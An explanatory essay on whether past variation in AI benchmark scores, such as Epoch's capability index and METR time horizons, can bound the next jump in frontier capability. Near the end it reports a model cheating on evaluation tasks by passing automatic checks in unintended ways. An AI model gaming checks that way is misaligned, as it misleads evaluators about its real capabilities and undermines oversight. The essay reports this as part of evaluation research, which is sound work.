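# Can past variation in AI benchmarks bound the next jump in capability?

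## What it means to bound the next jump

AI developers and outside evaluators measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a model that solves 620 of the 1,000 problems in a mathematics benchmark scores 62%. Laboratories release new models every few weeks, so the scores form a series over time. People who have to judge models that do not exist yet often assume that the next improvement will fall within the range of past ones. From this they derive a bound, which is a value that the next score should stay below, with a stated probability and under stated conditions.

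In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the highest score of any model to that date. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs the index, lists thirteen models that set a new record between September 2024 and that release. The twelve steps from one record-holder to the next averaged 2.2 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5. A step two standard deviations above the average would be 5.2 points, so a forecaster that June might have said the next record-holder would score below about 168.

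The forecaster has made several assumptions along the way. To see them, it helps to know first what the 162.5 is.

### Two scales for measuring progress

Single benchmarks wear out quickly. The best models soon score close to 100%, and from then on the benchmark no longer separates them, a state known as saturation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting many benchmarks and many models on one scale, much as chess ratings put players who never met on one scale. The ECI applies their approach. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the score to expect is

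expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability score (ECI) of 140 should get 25% on it, a model at 145 should get 48%, and a model at 150 should get 72%. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed benchmark scores. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so only differences between ECI scores are meaningful.

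METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses a different scale, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model should complete successfully half the time. METR pays professionals to do software tasks and times them, runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

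Time horizons grow exponentially, so METR reports their growth as a doubling time. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

### Four things called variance

"Past variation" can mean any of four quantities. They have different sizes, and they answer different questions.

One kind of variation is the measurement error in a single model's score. Epoch gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the previous record-holder GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7, so the data don't settle whether the latest model is more capable. METR's time-horizon estimates are even less precise. Its January 2026 revision of the measure put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* treats each score as an instrument reading with its own error bar,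 whose size depends on where the model sits on the benchmark's curve. This kind of variation reflects how precisely we know an existing model's capability and gives no information about the next model's.

*Residual scatter* is the spread of models' scores around a trend line. A straight line through Epoch's thirteen record-holders rises by 14 points a year, and the standard deviation of their scores around it is about 1.2 points. GPT-5 Pro is furthest from the line, at 2.2 points below. Residual scatter indicates how far a new model would land from the line if the line continued. Part of it is score error, because a model that Epoch has measured badly will appear to be off the trend.

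The June forecaster used the *spread of frontier steps*. The steps in Epoch's series range from 0.3 points (GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro) to 6.0 (OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1), and their spread bears on how much the next record will add to the last. But it doesn't account for the time between records. Gemini 2.5 Pro added 2.0 points after the previous record had stood for 104 days, and then o3 added 2.4 after only 16. Step size also depends on when laboratories choose to release their models. The same progress would appear as many small steps if a company released a model every month, and as one very large step if it released one a year.

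Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability frontier, meaning the best score reached so far, rises by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. For time horizons since 2023, METR's January revision gives a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Over six months, that range of rates would multiply the horizon by 2.2 to 3.3. These intervals describe uncertainty in the slope, and therefore in where the trend line, which is an average, will be. Predicting where a single new model will be requires a prediction interval, which is always wider because it adds the residual scatter to the uncertainty about the line.

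Mixing these up can produce badly wrong bounds in either direction. The confidence interval for the slope is far too narrow to use as a range for the next model's score, while the full error bar of a single time horizon is so wide that using it as the range of plausible progress would exclude almost nothing.

### Jump, acceleration and trend break

Suppose the frontier stood at 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 at five half-yearly readings. The trend implies 125 for the sixth, but the actual reading is 135. Here are three ways the series might continue.

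| What happened | Sixth reading | The next three |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 135 | 140, 145, 150 |
| Acceleration | 135 | 150, 165, 180 |
| Trend break that also changes the scatter | 135 | 136, 158, 160 |

A jump is a one-off gain far larger than the earlier trend implies for the time elapsed. Progress then continues from a higher level at the old rate of five points per half-year. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate, here from five points to fifteen. A trend break is a change in the process that produces progress, so that the old level, slope or scatter no longer applies. This term is broader than the other two. A lasting acceleration is normally a trend break in the slope, but a jump may be either a break in the level or a rare large draw from an unchanged process. In the last row, the steps are 15, 1, 22 and 2, and a forecaster who still used the old scatter would be wrong nearly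 every time.

At the sixth reading, all three rows are identical. The 135 could even be a measurement error, with a true value close to 125. Only results from later models can show which explanation is right, and the answer makes a large difference to the bound. By the ninth reading, a forecaster who kept to the old trend would be 10 points too low if there was a jump and 40 points too low if there was an acceleration.

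Something like this happened in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures at around the same time. The 6.0-point step from o1-mini to o1 came at the start of this period, and in December 2024 nobody could have told from the scores alone whether it was a lucky release or the beginning of a faster trend.

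### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the inference from past variation to a bound on the next model needs all of the following.

1. **Equal steps on the scale stand for comparable gains.** Epoch designed the ECI so that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It also warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, and time horizon is an obvious case. If five points double the horizon, then five points take a one-hour model to two hours and an eight-hour model to sixteen. An evaluator whose danger threshold is in hours can't assume that a tight bound in points is a tight bound on risk. There is a more mundane problem too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind such forecasts, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always preserve the old scale, in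 which case some of the "steps" compare unlike units.

2. **The next step comes from the same process as the past ones.** The main reason to believe this is that the inputs have grown steadily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the growth of training compute (the computation that goes into building a model) at fourfold to sixfold a year for frontier models since 2010. If a smooth input drives the scores, smooth scores are what one should expect. But the same review lists as a limitation that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and Ho and colleagues concede that their own forecast takes no account of what drives the trend. More data of the same kind would not help much here, since a new training method leaves no trace in the scores of models built without it.

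3. **There are enough past steps to show how often very large ones occur.** The June forecaster had twelve. Take away the single step from o1-mini to o1, and the average plus two standard deviations drops from 5.2 points to 3.8, which lowers the bound from about 168 to about 166. The step in question, at 6.0 points, is larger than either allowance. Nor are the twelve independent. Ten of the thirteen record-holders came from OpenAI, and two of the smallest steps separate versions of one model (o3 and o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* reports the same weakness across the field, with repeated observations that depend heavily on a small number of sources.

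4. **The series leaves out nothing important.** METR tells readers not to treat its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models; in May 2026 it had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Other models never reach the public at all. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model it had no plans to release. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, that model is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, its counterpart in the comparison, according to the commentator who writes as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One and a half points is a small lead. The difficulty is that an outsider who fits a trend to public releases has no way of knowing in advance whether the hidden lead is 1.5 points or ten.

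Each premise can fail on its own. A series with an excellent scale and a complete record might still be too short, and a long series is of little use if a new method has just replaced the process that produced it.

### A bound is a conditional probability

Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish a ceiling. "The next model will stay below 168" is shorthand for a statement such as "if the past process continues, there is a 97.5% chance that the next model will score below 168". One result in forty should exceed such a bound even if the process does continue. The forecaster's calculation also does not fully justify the 97.5%, because the rule of two standard deviations gives roughly that figure only if the steps follow a bell curve and their true average and spread are known.

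The condition matters more than the percentage. Write Y for the bound:

P(score > Y) = P(no break) × P(score > Y, given no break) + P(break) × P(score > Y, given a break)

Past variation helps estimate one of these terms, the chance of exceeding Y given no break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 2.5%, that the chance of a trend break over the period is 10%, and that half of all breaks would push the score past Y. Then the overall chance of exceeding the bound is 0.9 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.5, or a little over 7%, nearly three times the stated 2.5%. Most of that comes from the chance of a break and the share of breaks that exceed Y, which were not estimated from the benchmark series. METR made the no-break condition explicit when it set an upper bound on six months of progress at OpenAI in November 2025, writing that it could not rule out significant trend breaks.

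A score above the bound could therefore be the one-in-forty event or a sign that the condition has failed. The forecaster should react very differently in the two cases.

### Why evaluators need a bound at all

Testing each model without considering the next could reveal some dangers too late. METR's November assessment covered, among other things, AI systems that could speed up AI research more than tenfold. Such a system could start causing harm inside the company before any public release. METR therefore focused on bounding the risk from models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before releasing the one under test.

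An assessment made today has to hold until the next one. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and several models can set new records in that time. Between 11 December 2025 and 9 June 2026, four new models raised Epoch's frontier by a total of 7.4 points. That is more than the 5.2 points the June forecaster allowed for a single step, though no single step in that period came close to 5.2. A bound on the next model is therefore too low to bound the next six months. For a model released half a year after Claude Fable 5, a 95% prediction interval around the fitted line has an upper limit of about 172, compared with the 168 the forecaster calculated, and that figure still assumes no break in the trend.

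The gap between assessments matters in practice. The claims in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time outside reviewers finished their review, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that the report's claims did not apply to it. thezvi estimated that the step between the two models was equal to several release cycles.

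## What statistical theory allows past variation to say

The simplest model that connects past steps to the next one is the random walk with drift. Each new record is the old record plus an average gain plus a random deviation:

C(k+1) = C(k) + μ + ε(k+1)

C(k) is the score of the k-th record-holder. The drift μ is the average step, and ε is a deviation with mean zero and a fixed standard deviation σ. The deviations are independent, but each one permanently shifts the scores that follow. If a model scores two points higher than expected, the forecast for every later model rises by two points.

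### The prediction interval for one step

A forecaster doesn't know μ or σ and has to estimate both from the steps seen so far. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for the next step is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past steps, x̄ is their average and s is their standard deviation (with n − 1 in the denominator). The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which accounts for s being an estimate. For a 95% interval, t is 3.18 with four past steps and 2.20 with twelve, and it approaches 1.96 as n grows. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the new step, and the 1/n accounts for the error in the estimated average. A confidence interval for the average step keeps only the 1/n, so with twelve steps it is a little over a quarter as wide as the interval for the new step.

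The June 2026 forecaster added two standard deviations to the average of twelve steps, which allowed for a step of up to 5.2 points. The full formula gives 5.7. The correction is small because, with twelve steps, t has already fallen most of the way to its large-sample value.

Looking several steps ahead makes a bigger difference. For the total gain over the next h steps the interval becomes

h × x̄ ± t × s × √(h + h²/n)

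If the frontier follows a random walk, four more records, as many as appeared in the half-year up to Claude Fable 5, could take it to about 179. The interval around a fitted trend line has an upper end of about 172 for a similar period. The random-walk bound is about seven points higher because deviations accumulate in a random walk, while a trend-line model treats each one as temporary. Thirteen record-holders are too few to show which model is better.

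### The interval in the summer of 2024

Suppose a forecaster had used the one-step formula just before the first reasoning models arrived. The scores below come from the June 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table.

| Record-holder | Release | ECI | Step | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.82 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.86 | 1.04 | 352 |
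| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.57 | 0.71 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.78 | 1.21 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.22 | 38 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.85 | 5.85 | 84 |

The four steps up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet average 1.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The interval is 1.05 ± 3.18 × 0.24 × 1.12, which runs from 0.2 to 1.9. The next step was 5.85, about three times the upper limit. Under the statistical model's assumptions, the chance of a step that large was about one in 5,000.

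This calculation ignores the calendar. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the frontier rose 4.2 points in 464 days, or about 3.3 points a year. At that rate o1-preview delivered 1.8 years of progress in 84 days. (The 6 points a year quoted earlier for models without reasoning training comes from a line that runs to February 2025 and includes several models released after o1-preview. At 6 points a year, the step is worth about one year.)

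Taking time into account makes the step look more impressive, but it also makes the interval much wider. If the random walk runs in calendar time, both the drift and the variance of a step should grow in proportion to the days elapsed. The past then looks far less regular, because one point of progress took almost a year and then three more gains of about a point came within four months. For an 84-day gap, the upper limit rises from 1.9 to 5.2 points. A step of 5.85 is still outside the interval, but the chance of a step that large is now about one in 55. Since two reasonable versions of the same model give such different limits from the same four steps, neither limit deserves much weight.

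Nobody could have made this calculation at the time, because Ho and colleagues published the method behind the index only in December 2025. The scores are hindsight estimates that shift whenever Epoch refits the index. In Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, the same four steps are 0.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2, which raises the simple limit from 1.9 to 2.5 without any new model. Which model led in June 2026 depends on the edition. GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points in the earlier edition and behind it by 0.8 in the later one. The steps are also subject to selection, because each record-holder by definition beats the last. No step can be negative, so a symmetric bell curve is at best an approximation.

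Epoch AI also computes an interval for the next frontier model that includes the measurement error the four-step formula leaves out. It resamples the benchmark data 500 times, fits a trend line to each resampled set of scores, adds Student-t scatter around each line, and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the pooled result. For models without reasoning training, the upper edge in mid-September 2024 is about 137.7. Both o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6), released the same day, fall below it. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December, above the upper edge of 139.2 at the time. This test is lenient because five of the ten models used to fit the line came out after o1-preview. Still, it suggests that the evidence for a break in the pattern comes more from o1 than from the model that first exceeded the simple interval. Only curve fitting can address whether the slope changed too.

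### Dropping the bell curve

The one-in-5,000 figure depends heavily on the bell curve. A much weaker assumption is exchangeability: the past steps and the next one could have come in any order with equal probability, like cards in a shuffled deck. With n past steps there are n + 1 cards, and each is equally likely to be the highest. The chance that the next step exceeds all the earlier ones is therefore

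1 / (n + 1)

whatever the distribution looks like (ignoring ties). With four past steps it is one in five. That some step after Claude 3.5 Sonnet would set a new record for size was hardly surprising, then. What was surprising was that it set the record by more than four points, and here the rule is of no use. It assigns the same 20% whether the next-largest step turns out to be 1.3 points or 13. It limits how often a record step comes and puts no limit on how large it is.

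Without the assumption of a bell curve, high confidence also requires many past steps. A forecaster needs 19 to claim with 95% probability that the next step will stay below the largest one so far, and 39 to claim it with 97.5%. Four steps can support 80% at most.

By June 2026 there were enough steps for a 95% bound. The series from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro has 22, counting every model that beat all earlier ones and taking same-day releases in order of score. The largest step is o1's, at 6.2 points in the June edition. If the steps are exchangeable, the next one has a 1 in 23 chance (4.3%) of exceeding it. Under the same assumption, the largest of the next m steps exceeds the largest of the past n with probability m / (n + m), which for the next ten steps is 10 in 32, or 31%.

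Step sizes can be exchangeable even when the pace of progress changes. The 15 steps after o1 average 1.2 points, close to the 1.05-point average of the four steps before o1-preview, so judged by size alone, both groups could come from the same distribution. But the early steps came 116 days apart on average and the later ones 33 days apart, so the frontier rose about four times as fast after o1.

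### Fifteen steps without a large one

The largest of those 15 later steps was Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 2.95 points over GPT-5 Pro, less than half of o1's 6.2. This doesn't prove that six-point steps no longer happen.

Suppose each step has some fixed chance p of being that large, independently of the others. The chance of 15 steps without one is (1 − p)¹⁵. The highest p that the record doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

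p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 18%

So if 15 steps include no large ones, the true rate of large steps could still be nearly one in five. (The approximation 3/n gives 20%.) If the rate were one in twenty, there would be no large steps in 15 almost half the time.

The 18% limit is probably too low, because the 15 steps are not independent. They fall on only ten release dates, and several are between a model and its own "Pro" version. With ten independent trials, the limit would be 26%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 trials in a row without a large step, or about eight years of releases at the pace of those ten dates. The count is also biased because it starts just after o1, which leaves out the only two large steps in the series. Over all 22 steps, the observed rate is 9%.

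### Heavy tails and the peso problem

A distribution has heavy tails when the chance of a large value shrinks only slowly as the value grows. In two hypothetical distributions of steps, one step in 44 lands more than 3 points above the mean. If the first is a bell curve, a step more than 6 points above the mean comes once in about 31,600. If the second follows a power law in which doubling the distance above the mean divides the chance of exceeding it by eight, such a step comes once in 352. With a bound set at 3 points above the mean, the steps that broke it would average 3.6 points above the mean under the bell curve and 4.5 under the power law.

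A forecaster can't distinguish these two from a short series. Either one would produce an average of 0.5 steps above 3 points in a series of 22, and they differ almost entirely above that mark. The actual series has 20 steps below 3 points, two near 6 and none in between. A heavy tail could produce that pattern, but so could two different processes, one for ordinary releases and one for new training methods, as in a mixture model.

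A sample that happens not to contain a rare event gives a misleading picture of the risk, which economists call the peso problem. Mexico pegged its currency to the dollar for more than twenty years, until 1976. During that time Mexican bank deposits paid noticeably more interest than American ones, which would have looked like risk-free profit to someone who considered only the exchange rate. Milton Friedman is usually credited with pointing out that the extra interest made sense if savers feared a devaluation. Kellogg Insight describes the same concern about the carry trade, in which investors borrow in a low-interest currency and lend in a high-interest one, because one sudden devaluation can erase years of gains.

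A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a sample can be. Suppose a deposit earns an extra 3% a year but carries a 5% annual chance of a devaluation that costs 40%. The true average advantage is about 1% a year. Yet 36% of twenty-year histories contain no devaluation, and an analyst using one of them will report a 3% advantage with no variation and a prediction interval of zero width.

Something similar happened in the frontier series in 2024. Before o1-preview, the upper limit for the next step was 1.9 points, and the o1-preview step exceeded it. Adding that step to the sample raised the limit to 8.6 points under the same formula. By the time o1 arrived, the sample also included the o1-mini step and the limit was 7.3 points, so the o1 step, the largest in the series, fell within the interval.

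In Mexico, interest rates provided evidence of the danger, separate from the exchange-rate series. But a table of benchmark scores comes with no similar second source of evidence, so a forecaster who wants a warning has to look beyond past scores, for example at changes in how laboratories train models.

### Location shifts

With heavy tails the process stays the same and occasionally produces something extreme. Forecasters in economics have worried more about the process itself changing. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, set out why some changes ruin forecasts and others do little harm. Take a quantity y that depends on several influences:

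y = θ + β₁(z₁ − κ₁) + β₂(z₂ − κ₂) + … + ε

θ is the long-run average of y. Each z is an influence, κ is that influence's own average, and β is the strength of its effect. Now suppose the forecaster has never heard of z₂ and leaves it out. Because z₂ − κ₂ averages zero, the forecasts are still right on average. They are less precise, but the forecaster has already seen that imprecision in the past data, and an interval based on past errors has about the right width. A poor model of a stable process doesn't fail in the sense that matters here.

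If θ moves to a new value θ*, however, each forecast is wrong by θ* − θ on average, in the same direction every time, until the forecaster revises the estimate. Castle and colleagues call this a location shift. They show that if every β and κ changes but θ does not, the errors become larger but are not biased in either direction. They also show that a forecaster who knew the exact process before the shift would make the same errors, so better knowledge of the past does not prevent them. An earlier book by Clements and Hendry traced forecast failure to such shifts.

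For the capability frontier, y is the gain per year and θ is the drift. If the drift goes from 3.3 points a year to 14, a forecaster who keeps the old value falls a further 10.7 points behind every year. No estimate of σ from before the shift can predict this error.

In *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* (Economics Observatory), Castle and Hendry fitted a simple model to monthly UK output from January 2017 to December 2019 and used it to forecast 2020, with intervals meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time. When the pandemic hit, output fell by far more than those intervals allowed. Slower shifts also cause forecast errors. After the financial crisis, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility kept predicting that productivity would return to its pre-2008 growth, and kept being too optimistic.

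Re-estimating the trend from very recent data cuts the typical error of those productivity forecasts to a third. But this works only once the shift has begun to appear in the data, and Castle and Hendry concede that little can be done before a large unexpected shift. A bound on the next model needs protection against a shift that has not yet appeared in the data.

### Where the intervals work

Prediction intervals still work for stable processes, and some processes are stable. The result about omitted influences shows that even a crude model is roughly as accurate as its past errors imply, as long as the averages don't change. Economics Observatory notes that the model behind the failed output forecast usually does reasonably well in forecasting competitions, and that its forecasts would have been reasonably accurate without the pandemic. They therefore still provide an estimate of the output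 lost to the pandemic. Similarly, the gap between 1.9 and 5.85 points is a rough measure of how unusual o1-preview was. Tests of such intervals on other technologies give a better idea of how often outcomes fall within them.

The frontier had a stable stretch after o1. In the September edition of the table, the first five steps after o1, up to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, average 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.1. From these, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.8 points for the next step. The next six steps, through Claude Fable 5, all stayed below that limit, and the largest was 3.2.

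A forecaster with five steps in October 2025 was therefore right six times in a row, while one with four steps in August 2024 was wrong the first time. They could not have told from their samples which of them was in the safer position. If anything, the 2024 forecaster would have seemed safer, because in the same edition of the table the steps before the 2024 surprise had a standard deviation of 0.4, less than half that of the steps before the calm stretch.

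## How much of the variation comes from the measurement

Part of the spread in past steps comes from how the models were measured. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of models it had already tested, using a larger set of tasks and different software to run them. The new estimates gave different steps between those models.

| Step | Old estimates | New estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version to November 2023 version | 5.4 to 8.5 minutes (×1.6) | 3.5 to 3.6 minutes (×1.0) |
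| o3 to GPT-5 | 94 to 138 minutes (×1.5) | 121 to 214 minutes (×1.8) |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 138 to 289 minutes (×2.1) | 214 to 320 minutes (×1.5) |

Claude Opus 4.5 was a bigger advance than GPT-5 on the old estimates but a smaller one on the new estimates. The improvement between the two versions of GPT-4 almost disappears on the new estimates. METR attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the choice of tasks and random noise in the runs, and a smaller share to the software.

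The argument from past variation assumes that equal steps on the scale represent comparable gains in capability, and that the series of past scores leaves out nothing important. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how capability is measured.

### How METR fits a time horizon

The success curve that METR fits for each model is a logistic one, which falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

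P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how fast the chance of success drops each time t doubles. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. It has the same form as the ECI formula, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty.

The fit works well when the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point. But if a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and also most of the suite's longest tasks, of which there are twenty that take eight hours each, finding where the curve crosses 50% means extending it past the last task.

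| Eight-hour tasks solved | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 18 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 30 hours |
| 15 of 20 | 64 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 280 hours |

Starting from 15 successes, one more failure roughly halves the estimate, while one more success more than quadruples it. The error is larger upward because each extra success flattens the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% only at a much longer task length. Using twenty 64-hour tasks would remove most of this error. With nine, ten or eleven successes on them, a curve through the one-hour and 64-hour tasks gives an estimate of 45, 64 or 97 hours, respectively.

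METR's suite had few long tasks. After the January revision, 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The times for the other 26 were estimates. Even so, doubling the number of long tasks lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved METR's first estimate, 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time, so the correction matters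 much less than the width of the interval.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and that METR gives no precise estimates above that length.

Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which was two months older. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. The uncertainty about this one model is therefore several times larger than its gain over GPT-5.2.

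### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

One model can be measurably better than another even when their intervals overlap. METR's intervals allow for the chance that a completely different set of tasks would have given a different answer. But all the models attempt largely the same tasks, and an easy set raises every horizon together, so the comparison between two models is more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

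*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend to allow for uncertainty in human task times, which METR treats as exactly known. This widens the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But an error that changes all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

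ErnestScribbler points out one bias that this argument might not cover. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the scale would be compressed at the top. Testing for this bias requires data that METR has not published. The choice of tasks matters more than how they are timed. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

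A forecaster who wants a bound can therefore rely fairly well on the slope, but not on the individual steps. The largest steps are also the most likely to be recorded as too small, because METR stops giving precise values at the top of its range. For example, entering Claude Mythos Preview as 16 hours gives a gain of 0.4 doublings over Claude Opus 4.6, but if the true figure were 55 hours, the gain would be 2.2 doublings.

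### Cheating and harnesses

In June 2026 METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by passing a task's automatic check in a way the designers hadn't intended. METR did not regard the figures as robust. The highest is 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

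Which value to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know, so more tasks would not settle it. An evaluator has good reason to treat cheating as failure when measuring how much honest work the model can do, but not when looking for an upper bound, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to solve the task properly.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. This software, which evaluators call the harness, passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages what the model keeps in view. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% with the standard harness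 in July. The 37-point difference between the two harnesses is larger than the 32-point difference between the two models.

The foundation reasonably treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models, but a history built only from standard scores leaves out what the same models can do with better support. A better harness could therefore push an existing model past a bound based on that history.

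### The same scores on three scales

Suppose four models come out at equal intervals, and an evaluator reports their results in three ways. The first column is the share of tasks solved. The second is a capability score from a logistic model like the ECI, with a slope of one. The third is the length of task a model can handle, assuming that each capability point doubles it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Capability | Task length |
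|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 1 hour |
| B | 73% | 1 | 2 hours |
| C | 88% | 2 | 4 hours |
| D | 95% | 3 | 8 hours |

Progress slows down in the first column, with gains of 23, 15 and 7 points. It is steady in the second column and speeds up in the third, with gains of one, two and four hours. All three columns describe the same four models, and anyone can convert one column into another.

Suppose the bound is that the next gain will be no larger than the largest so far. This limits the fifth model to 4 on the capability scale, or to 12 hours if gains are measured in task length. If the straight line continues, the model reaches a capability of 4 and a task length of 16 hours, which is within the first limit but above the second. On the percentage scale the limit is 118%, which is above the maximum score and so excludes no possible result.

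The amount of past variation depends on the scale. The same steps have no spread in capability points and a large spread in hours. Dropping the assumption that steps follow a bell curve doesn't solve this. After n steps, the chance that the next one will be the largest yet is 1 in (n + 1), but only if the steps are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Steps that are steady in capability points can't be exchangeable in hours, because each step in hours is larger than the one before.

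Once a forecaster has set a bound, converting it to another scale doesn't change its probability. "Below 8 hours" and "below a capability of 3" are the same claim. The choice of scale causes problems earlier, when the forecaster uses the size of past steps to set the bound.

### Is there a good y-axis?

Some critics conclude that AI capability has no good y-axis. They argue that a model that does better on most benchmarks is probably more capable, but that the scores don't show how much more. Similarly, a student who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but nobody would say 50% better. If benchmarks can only rank models, "twice as big a step as usual" has no definite meaning.

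This objection applies to the ECI because its distances come from the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve of the same form. Other curves could fit the data about as well but would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. If Epoch dropped the assumption of a common shape, the index would give only the order of the models.

The mix of benchmarks has changed too. Many of those introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Some of the index's acceleration in 2024 could come from giving more weight to what the new models did best. METR's suite also combines different kinds of task, very short ones and longer ones, so both measures may be distorted in the same way, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks.

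One reply is to use natural units such as hours, which have a true zero, so eight hours is twice four, but taking hours literally leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in METR's January table and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours, so the gain of about 6.7 hours from a single update would count as a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. The hours also depend on who does the task and what kind of task it is. METR (2026) lists this among the limits of its measure, noting that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and about two minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on making coffee in the real world.

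Defenders of item response models, the family of statistical models that includes the ECI, argue that these models account for each benchmark's difficulty, so a low score on a hard new test doesn't register as a decline. They also argue that reasonable changes to the shape of the curve mostly alter small details and leave the long rise intact. This is a good defence of the trend, but it helps less with bounding the next step, because the average step of 2.2 points is small enough to be one of the details those changes alter.

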